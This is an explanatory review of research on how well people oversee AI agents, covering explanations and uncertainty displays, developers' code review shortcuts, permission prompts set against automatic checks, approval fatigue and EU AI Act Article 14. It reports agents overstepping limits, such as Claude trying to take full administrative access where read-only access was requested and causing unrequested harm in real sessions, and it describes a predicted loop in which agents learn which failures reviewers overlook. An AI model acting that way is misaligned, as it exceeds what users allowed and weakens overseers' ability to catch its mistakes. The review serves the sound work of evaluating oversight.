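In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. This doesn't support their conclusion that reasoning text persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Showing people an argument for the answer raised acceptance of both, which fits the conclusion better, although the increase was larger for right answers.

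Giving arguments on both sides had the most promising result, but its improvement over giving the answer alone could be due to chance. Each percentage for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgements, so the improvement is about seven fewer mistakes. Two-sided arguments may also confuse people who already know the answer. Among participants who said they knew it, accuracy was 61.5% with arguments on both sides and 80.0% with the answer alone, though these figures also come from a small number of judgements.

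An earlier experiment, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also raised doubts about this approach. Whether they were right or wrong, people were less confident with explanations, including two-sided ones, than with passages retrieved from other sources.

### Showing where the AI is unsure

If a confident tone makes people trust wrong answers, an AI could use hesitant wording when it is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People were then better at judging which answers were right than with ordinary explanations. But when people answered multiple-choice questions themselves, their accuracy did not improve.

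This may be because people who doubt an answer still have to find a better one, and most participants lacked the knowledge to do so. When they gave a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning could be more useful to someone who can look up the answer.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested uncertainty warnings on 192 people who could follow links and search the web. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on half of them. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each supporting or opposing argument, and a third saw text with uncertain words highlighted in red. A comparison group saw no uncertainty information.

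None of the three designs made people's answers significantly more accurate. Highlighting words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and the increase was not clearly limited to correct answers. Readers may have assumed that words without highlighting were safe to trust. The highlighting was also based on how likely the model was to choose a particular word, and that likelihood can be low because a synonym would fit equally well, even when there is little uncertainty about the fact.

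The diagram had a different drawback, which was that people who saw it clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches than people who saw no uncertainty information. They were also less confident in their own answers, so feeling certain doesn't seem to be why they checked less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. If so, a display meant to encourage checking partly replaced it, even though the scores came from a model that can be overconfident when it is wrong. The size of the drop is uncertain because the figures in the paper's text don't match those in its table when the results are split into right and wrong answers.

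How a system words its uncertainty may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study in which expressing medium uncertainty increased trust. Users may see a system that admits some doubt as more honest, and so find its remaining mistakes more persuasive.

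Showing how uncertain an AI is can also reduce trust in sound information. Li and Aral found that highlighting made people less willing to trust and share AI answers, whether it marked high or low confidence. Green highlighting was meant to reassure readers, but it may have reminded them that the AI could be wrong.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Another approach is to have people form their own judgement before the AI gives its answer, so they can compare the two. Lena could write down which appointment times suit her before seeing the one her agent recommends. If she had written "before noon" and the agent chose three o'clock, she would notice the conflict without searching for an error.

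Designers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. The best-known test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021), predates current chatbots. It compared simple explanations with designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or request it. The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

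Evidence from language models is less encouraging. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) of several ways to make people rely less on these models' advice. They reduced overreliance, but did not make people better at relying on the advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, in which people answered questions about an AI's plan, also gave no clear evidence that making people think helped them find errors.

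### The cost of rejecting correct answers

Making people more sceptical can do more harm than good if the AI is usually right. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people caught the most wrong answers when they saw sources without explanations. They accepted more right answers when they saw both. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, then

share of questions people answer correctly = p × (agreement when it is right) + (1 − p) × (disagreement when it is wrong)

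Using the rates from the experiment gives these results:

| How often the AI is right | Sources only | Explanations and sources | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.6% | 51.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 69.2% | 74.2% | 90% |

Leaving out the explanation gives slightly better results when the AI is right half the time, but including it is better when the AI is more accurate. With the more accurate AI, accepting every answer is better still. The calculation assumes that people would be just as sceptical of the more accurate AI, though they would probably learn to trust it more. It also treats all errors as equally serious, although a single wrong dose of medicine could do more harm than many needlessly rejected answers.

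People also preferred answers that had both explanations and sources, and rated them as better justified than answers with sources alone. A company that chose a design by user satisfaction would therefore keep the explanations, even though people caught fewer wrong answers when they saw them.

The balance may have shifted further since these experiments. Even those published in 2026 used older models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and the researchers often arranged for half of the answers to be wrong. People may respond similarly to a long explanation or a citation whichever model produced it. But newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, so if people stayed equally sceptical, a larger share of their rejections would be mistaken, as in the example of the 1,000 assertions.

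## What people say they check, from interviews and surveys

Surveys differ widely on how many people check AI output. Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), and nearly all reported checking chatbot answers at least sometimes. Only 39 said they never verified a response, and 14 said they always did. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of users said they compared AI output with outside sources. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one survey in which fewer than a third of users verified AI-generated content, and another in which 66% of employees trusted it without checking.

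Much of this variation could come from differences in the questions. Someone who checks one answer in ten has a review rate of only 10%, but still counts among the 96% in the American survey who verify at least sometimes. The survey is therefore compatible with the experiment by Ding and colleagues, in which people checked the citations for just under 10% of answers.

Surveys are more useful for learning why people check. The most common reasons Warren and colleagues recorded were wanting accurate information for oneself (58.5%) and wanting to be sure before passing it on (52.2%). In addition, 38.9% said they checked when the subject was important or the stakes were high. In a separate set of interviews, one woman said she would click on a source, but probably not when she was in a rush. She also took a "high confidence" label to mean that the AI had already verified its answer, so she wouldn't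 need to.

### Shortcuts in reviewing an agent's code

The 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 mostly described reviewing finished code. Before the agent began coding, they also set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and worked out a plan with it, often splitting the task into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because it finished each small piece quickly.

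Reviewing the code was slow because the developers hadn't written it. One compared it to reading somebody else's handwriting. When they asked the agent to fix a problem, they felt they had to review everything again, since it might have changed other parts of the code as well. To save time, they used four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did
- taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct
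- skimming the code or the agent's summary for anything odd
- trusting the agent on subjects they didn't know well

Relying on the plan fails when the agent departs from it or makes decisions it doesn't cover. One developer had seen an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project, then forget it hours later and decide differently in another part. Someone who read only the plan would miss the inconsistency.

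Tests can pass while the code breaks something they don't cover. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes a reviewer whose team accepted an AI-written fix for a bug. The fix worked and would have passed a test for that bug, but it would also have caused a fault in how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after adding the fix to the main code.

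Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is a poor way to find mistakes inside a function. One of the 17 developers looked over every function's name and inputs before submitting code. That check would probably have missed the faulty billing function in *Looks Fine to Me*, because the mistake was in how the function handled refunds.

Developers who don't know a subject may read the code carefully and still be unable to judge it. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when their answers agreed. But both agents may make the same mistake, such as assuming that prices include tax when the prompt doesn't mention that they exclude it.

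Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as practical ways to cope with more material than anyone can read. Some developers used them selectively. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo prototype. Another read every line of code for serious projects, because coworkers made decisions that depended on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. The interviews don't show how many errors either developer missed.

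### Developers who read every change

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed all the agent's changes. Three did not necessarily read the code, but they kept track of the agent's decisions and tested the program, and two of them stopped the agent from installing extra software. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent mainly to explain the existing program.

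The difference between the two studies is more likely to come from their methods than from better agents or changing habits, because Huang and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2025, almost the same months as the interviews. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked people about their work in general, so people could mention days when they cut corners. Huang and colleagues watched a single 45-minute session in which developers explained aloud to researchers what they were doing. Being watched may have made the developers more careful, and the session was too short for much unread code to pile up.

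The survey of 99 developers asked how often they felt they had to modify the agent's code, and the average answer was about half the time. It doesn't settle the matter because it didn't ask how often they read the code.

Neither study had a representative sample. Most of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees worked at the researchers' own company, where the cost of using AI mattered little. Huang and colleagues recruited 12 of their 13 observed developers through their own networks. To find likely enthusiasts for the survey, they contacted people active in AI projects on GitHub, and 6% replied.

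The studies also agree more than their conclusions suggest. According to Huang and colleagues, the nine developers who reviewed everything were working within their expertise, while the three who didn't always read the code were working outside theirs. This resembles the habit of trusting an agent on subjects one doesn't know well. The sample is small, but if the pattern is general, developers read agents' code least when they are least able to recognise its mistakes.

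### Putting more effort into the plan

Some developers try to reduce review by planning more carefully. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) draws on observations of 19 experienced developers and an analysis of 102 Reddit discussions from the summer of 2026. Developers described writing down which files the agent could change, what it must leave alone and how to tell when the work was finished. Some had a second AI criticise the plan before work began.

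They expected that with a good plan, they wouldn't have to watch the agent and correct it repeatedly. One Reddit user reported leaving agents to run for days. A developer in the observed group did other work or watched YouTube while waiting.

Park and colleagues conclude that developers concentrate their effort in planning, but their evidence doesn't show that planning has replaced review. In the first 30 Reddit discussions they analysed, they marked 366 passages about reviewing and 204 about planning. These counts don't measure time spent on either, and they had chosen the discussions with the most material on supervision. Still, people who had stopped reviewing would probably not have written so much about it.

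One developer said that a plan can't capture everything they want, so the agent fills some gaps by guessing, and the developer sees those guesses only in the finished work. Park and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether more planning reduces later corrections.

### Reviewers with too much to read

People who review their colleagues' code have less control over how much arrives. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review load, and then analysed 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026. Respondents said how often they had certain problems, and those who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding also said whether the problems had become more or less common:

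| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More common than before | Less common than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

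Overall, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before, and 22% found it easier. One interviewee said of people who submit code that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said they were expected to merge three pull requests a week. These pressures could help explain why human review fell at the company He and colleagues studied, where the records showed the decline but not the reasons.

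Of the respondents asked, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made reviewing faster. But people who used AI for reviewing found it slightly harder to keep up than people who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest that reviewers turn to AI because they have too much to read, in which case AI could be saving them time without solving that problem. After relying on AI, 46% were concerned at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient.

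The interview and survey results sometimes conflicted. Interviewees complained that authors repeated mistakes and failed to act on comments more often than before AI, while survey respondents more often reported the opposite. The interviewees were senior developers with unusually many reviews, so they may have seen the worst cases. Only about 9% of people invited to the survey responded, and those with strong feelings about code review may have been more likely to do so.

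### Doctors and office workers

Doctors who use AI scribes also report correcting very different shares of their notes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 general practitioners in the United Kingdom in August 2025, and 141 of them used an AI scribe. Among these users, 41% said they corrected nearly all of their notes and 16% corrected 10% or fewer.

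Like edit rates, these figures don't show how carefully the doctors read. It is also unclear whether respondents were reporting how often they changed notes or how often they corrected errors. Blease and colleagues elsewhere use the second reading, and a doctor who fixes nearly every error she sees could still leave most notes unchanged.

Among the users, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of their notes, though they may have missed others. Users also identified situations that need extra care. For example, 38% said errors were more common when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% said they were more common when patients had complex medical histories.

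*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 office workers and other professionals who used AI at work every week. Each was asked to describe three recent uses, which produced 936 usable examples. People said they had thought critically in 59% of them. Critical thinking included setting a goal and improving the prompt as well as checking the response, so the 59% doesn't measure how often people checked AI output.

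People said they thought critically to improve their work, avoid harmful mistakes or develop their skills. Some saw no need to when the task seemed minor or they trusted the AI. Others lacked time or didn't consider critical thinking part of their job. Some wanted to improve the AI's response but didn't know the subject well enough.

People were less likely to report critical thinking when they were confident that AI could do the task, and more likely when they were confident that they could do it themselves. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the AI's work was correct, so the survey can't show whether people trusted it too much. Each person also gave all their ratings at the same time, so someone who remembered struggling with an AI's answer might have reported both more thinking and less confidence in AI.

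The link with self-confidence fits what Huang and colleagues saw when developers worked on unfamiliar tasks. People who couldn't have done the work themselves may be less likely to inspect it, and less likely to notice an error if they do. Both factors in r × d would then be low for the same tasks.

### Where people's accounts differ from their behaviour

People may report more checking when a survey names the check. In *Alignment Debt*, 84.6% said they compared AI output with outside sources. When Lee and colleagues asked people to describe their critical thinking in their own words, only 114 of 319 (36%) mentioned such comparisons. The two groups differed, and people leave things out of written answers, so the true figure could lie between the two.

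Some people, including several interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me*, don't realise at the time that they are skipping a check. Others may feel satisfied without checking. Students who evaluated chatbots' answers in Ouyang and Narechania's study opened few of the references but mostly rated their satisfaction above four out of five.

Huang and colleagues cite a trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced programmers estimated afterward that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. In the same trial, 75% of the programmers said they read every line of AI-generated code. Since they misjudged their speed, they could also be wrong about how much they read.

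People's stated reasons are still useful, because different reasons call for different remedies. A log doesn't show whether a developer skipped the review because the code was a throwaway prototype or because a deadline was close. The developer with the prototype may need no help, but one facing a deadline needs more time or less code to review, and one who doesn't understand the code needs a colleague who does.

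## How much protection user review gives

Companies that sell agents usually count on users to catch some of the agents' mistakes. They treat user review as a safety layer, one of several protections that should each stop some of the harm the others miss. The case for relying on it has four premises:

- The user sees the action or output that contains the mistake.
- The user knows enough to recognise the mistake.
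- The user has time to check, and uses it.
- The user can still stop the action or undo it.

Review prevents harm only when all four are true of the same mistake. Suppose users see 80% of an agent's mistakes, know enough to recognise 80% of those, take the time to check 80% of the ones they could recognise, and can still stop or undo 80% of what they find. They would then stop

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

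of the mistakes, even though no single premise looks badly wrong.

### Where the premises hold

How far each premise holds depends on what the user is reviewing:

| | Sees the mistake | Can recognise it | Has time | Can stop or undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft message | Yes, unless something is missing | Yes, if it concerns what she meant to say; facts need checking | Usually | Until she sends it |
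| Permission prompt | One action, often without context | Only if the prompt makes the effect clear | The agent waits, but prompts add up | Yes, by refusing |
| Finished program | Yes, somewhere in the code | With the right test | Often not enough to read everything | Usually, until it affects real data or people |
| Completed booking | The result, but not the alternatives | If she compares it with what she wanted | Yes, for a single booking | Sometimes, and perhaps for a fee |

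A draft comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but the doctors in the patient-message experiment still missed about two thirds of the planted errors.

A permission prompt gives the user full control because the command hasn't run yet, but she may have no idea what it will do. A developer reviewing a finished program can open every file and restore the old version, but she may not think of the test that would reveal the error. Restoring the code also doesn't bring back customer records that the program deleted while it was running.

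Lena can recognise a wrong appointment more easily than a programmer can recognise faulty code, because she knows which Thursday she meant. She can cancel the wrong booking, but by the time she notices the mistake, the clinic may have given her old Tuesday slot to another patient.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls in other companies' software were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But one task can involve many calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task with 50 calls would have a

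1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33%

chance of including at least one. They are probably not spread evenly. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can undo a lot, and an agent that books and sends messages probably takes irreversible steps more often. The estimate is also rough because the Claude model that classified the calls could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

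Users can also reduce the damage before the agent starts. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes steering an agent beforehand, monitoring it while it works and auditing its actions afterwards. It treats all three as necessary but limited. Lena could steer her agent by telling it to keep the Tuesday appointment until the clinic has confirmed Thursday. A failed booking would then do less harm even if she noticed it late, but she has to foresee the risk.

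### What a second check adds

A second safety layer helps only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers makes it possible to measure this, because the company also ran its automatic check on the dangerous commands that the testers saw. According to Anthropic, the automatic check blocked 937 commands and the testers refused 143. The automatic check was the only one to stop 800 of them, and the testers were the only ones to stop six. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

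| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

For a company that already uses the automatic check, the commands that matter are the 116 it allowed. Testers caught

6 ÷ 116 ≈ 5%

of them. Adding human review to the automatic check would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding the automatic check to human review would have raised it from 13.6% to the same 89.6%.

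Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the automatic check blocked, but only six of the 116 that it missed. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Some commands may look harmless enough that both people and software miss them.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate checks gives an accurate estimate of safety only if their failures are unrelated. In that case, if two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions, only 1% get past both. But if both checks miss the same actions, 10% still get through, the same as with one check.

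The 5% figure is uncertain, partly because it rests on six catches. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same ones, the 116 misses could come from a few commands that happened to be hard to recognise.

The extra protection also took a lot of work. Every test session contained a dangerous command, and testers caught one that the automatic check had missed about once every 176 sessions. If only one real session in 100 contained a dangerous command, people would have to answer prompts through roughly 17,500 sessions for each extra catch. That could still be worthwhile if the catch saved a company's main database, but people are unlikely to keep reading carefully for that long.

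The experiment tested people and the automatic check separately, so it doesn't show how they would work together. If software handled the routine actions and referred only doubtful ones to users, they would see fewer prompts and might read them more carefully, but they might also assume the software had already ruled out any real danger. In Yan's experiment with the simulated assistant, people who saw fewer prompts did not make more careful decisions.

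### Mistakes that depend on what the user wanted

The 1,053 commands were clearly dangerous regardless of who had asked for help or why, but many of an agent's mistakes depend on what the user meant. A message to either of the two Sams in Lena's address book is harmless in itself and is a mistake only if she meant the other. If she wrote "let Sam know", an automatic check that compares her request with the agent's action may find nothing wrong. Lena can recognise the mistake immediately if the prompt shows the full name or address.

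If the automatic check stops a share a of the mistakes, and the user stops a share u of those it misses, then

share of mistakes that only the user stops = (1 − a) × u

For the dangerous commands, user review stopped another 11% × 5%, or about 0.6%. In an invented example, the automatic check catches 10% of messages to the wrong Sam, and Lena catches 60% of the rest, so her review stops another 54% of these mistakes. The same user could therefore add almost nothing against one kind of mistake and provide most of the protection against another.

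There is some indirect evidence that people contribute more when their own knowledge matters. Claude Code's users often reject plans, the university's security analysts closed alerts that their agent couldn't resolve, and people in Yan's experiment blocked about 60% of the unwanted actions. None of these studies ran an automatic check on the same mistakes, so they lack the figures for a second two-by-two table.

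Software can also catch such mistakes when the user has put their intention into words. In one case Anthropic describes, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automatic check detected that this was much more access than the person had requested.

Users also miss mistakes about their own wishes. When an agent compared aquarium tickets, only two of 12 people noticed that it had wrongly assumed where a family lived. People don't always know what they want until they see the options, so if a prompt shows only the chosen time, neither Lena nor an automatic check can recognise a poor choice.

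These differences are a reason to ask users about dates, recipients, prices and alternatives rather than technical commands. A prompt is most useful when the user can answer it with information the software doesn't have.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared manual and automatic approval in real work by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis.

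A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, an action the user could fully reverse, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a live company database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. The difference persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

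This doesn't show that manual approval leads to 2.6 times as much serious harm, because both percentages describe flagged sessions only. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and 63 of each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, but flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones in total, the results would be

63 ÷ 1,000 = 6.3%

63 ÷ 2,625 = 2.4%

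even though serious harm was equally common. The safety systems might flag more of the automatic sessions if, for example, those sessions were longer. Anthropic reports neither the number of sessions nor the share that its systems flagged in each mode.

Users also chose their own mode. A developer who works on a live database may keep manual approval because she knows that a mistake would do serious damage. Her sessions would then contain more serious harm than those of somebody building a demo, however well each form of approval worked. But if automatic sessions contained more actions, they had more chances to go wrong, and automatic approval could look even better when harm is compared per action.

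The grades add further uncertainty. A model judged how bad the harm was and whether the user had asked for it, and Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the model's grades. The comparison could still be sound if the model made the same kinds of mistakes in both groups, but a user's approvals in a manual session may have affected how the model judged what they wanted.

The result weakens the argument that manual approval works well once people have something to lose, because these were real users and serious unrequested harm occurred even in sessions with manual approval. The size of any advantage for automatic approval is still unknown.

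### Whether reviewing wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents erode the abilities people need to supervise them. Someone who uses an agent for a long time does less of the searching, doubting and comparing that a good review requires, and gradually gets out of practice. On this view, a company can't assume that users will keep catching mistakes as well as they did in their first week.

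They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign that an agent has done well. If a tired user approves a confident summary without checking it, training then favours more confident summaries, which make the next user less likely to check. An agent could also learn which of its failures people tend to overlook.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Research on skill loss mostly covers other kinds of automation, and the paper predicts the feedback loop but does not measure it. The rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues found fits the argument but has other possible explanations. In *Looks Fine to Me*, frequent delegators caught about as many silent errors as other people.

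Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, whereas an agent acts while the user tries to keep track of many steps. This reply is good for live supervision but weaker for drafts, which a user can judge before anything happens, like a search result.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs would help, but they point out that explanations can mislead people and that no display cures fatigue after a long session. They recommend that developers group related actions into one review and have users record their own view before seeing the agent's. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI.

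Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output to measure how often reviewers still catch them in ordinary work. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of helping them.

Many of these measures assume the user works for an organisation, but Lena has no colleague to take over when she is tired. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend a reviewer who does not benefit from approving the output, but Lena has a reason to approve it because she wants the errand finished.

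### Approving each step or being able to intervene

In February, Anthropic said that effective oversight doesn't require people to approve every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. It advised governments against requiring such approvals, because they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The low catch rate among Anthropic's testers supports these doubts about approving every action.

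That result doesn't show that intervention works better. A user can intervene only if she notices the problem in time, and interruption logs don't record the mistakes she missed. An email, for example, may be sent before she can stop it. The case for relying on intervention is stronger for a long coding task in which most steps are reversible and mistakes become visible along the way. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test, and that in other fields checking the work can require as much expertise as doing it.

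The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with its position, because reading two important requests a day is a different task from answering 200 routine prompts.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a broader move in this direction in the latest Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research. They found that approving actions one by one was already proving hard to sustain. Both Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and agents, identified approval fatigue as a core weakness in their responses to a consultation by the American standards agency NIST.

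One alternative is to adjust oversight to the length and stakes of a task. For example, OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmations, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive websites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. A refusal gives protection even if the user pays no attention, but it makes the agent less useful.

Relying on human oversight can also make a poor system look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green found that people often can't perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and argued that these policies can still legitimise flawed systems. An agency can point to the official who makes the final decision instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for use. Green proposed that agencies provide evidence that oversight will work before they rely on it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines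 light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning against treating human oversight as a panacea.

The same problem can arise with a permission prompt. If a company designs an agent on the assumption that users will stop 90% of dangerous commands, it expects 10% to get through. If users actually stop 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, then

86.4% ÷ 10% ≈ 8.6

times as many get through as the company planned for. The user's click may also make her seem responsible for an action that she had little chance of judging. This is an argument against counting on review without evidence, but it doesn't justify removing a prompt that lets Lena catch the wrong Sam.

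### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
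- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

An additional rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm an identification before an organisation acts on it. EU or member state law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

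The list covers much of what a user needs to see, judge and stop a mistake, but it sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't mention how much time the overseer must have. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could reasonably include enough time, but the article isn't explicit about this.

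Being aware of automation bias may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause the bias. It also questions how authorities could enforce an awareness requirement.

As of December 2026, the requirements of Article 14 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the law and in August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates, citing delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an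 implementation timeline updated in October 2026. By October, only one of the standards, on quality management, had come out.

The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of high-risk uses, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who can get a loan. A recruiter whose agent ranks applicants could therefore be using a high-risk system. The high-risk rules are not aimed at tasks like moving a dentist appointment or at most everyday programming.

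The AI Act has no separate category for agents. Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act* quotes European Commission guidance that the rules for AI systems apply to agents. A general agent could come under Article 14 because of how a company sells it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of purposes and doesn't consistently exclude the high-risk ones. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

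A provider can't avoid the high-risk category by having a person approve the system's decisions. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, and that it doesn't change what the systems are for.

Private users have less protection under these rules than employees do. "Deployers" must assign trained and supported overseers, but the definition quoted by VDE, a German technology association, excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. If Lena used a high-risk system at home, its provider would still have to design it for effective oversight, but nobody would have to make sure she had the training or support to oversee it.
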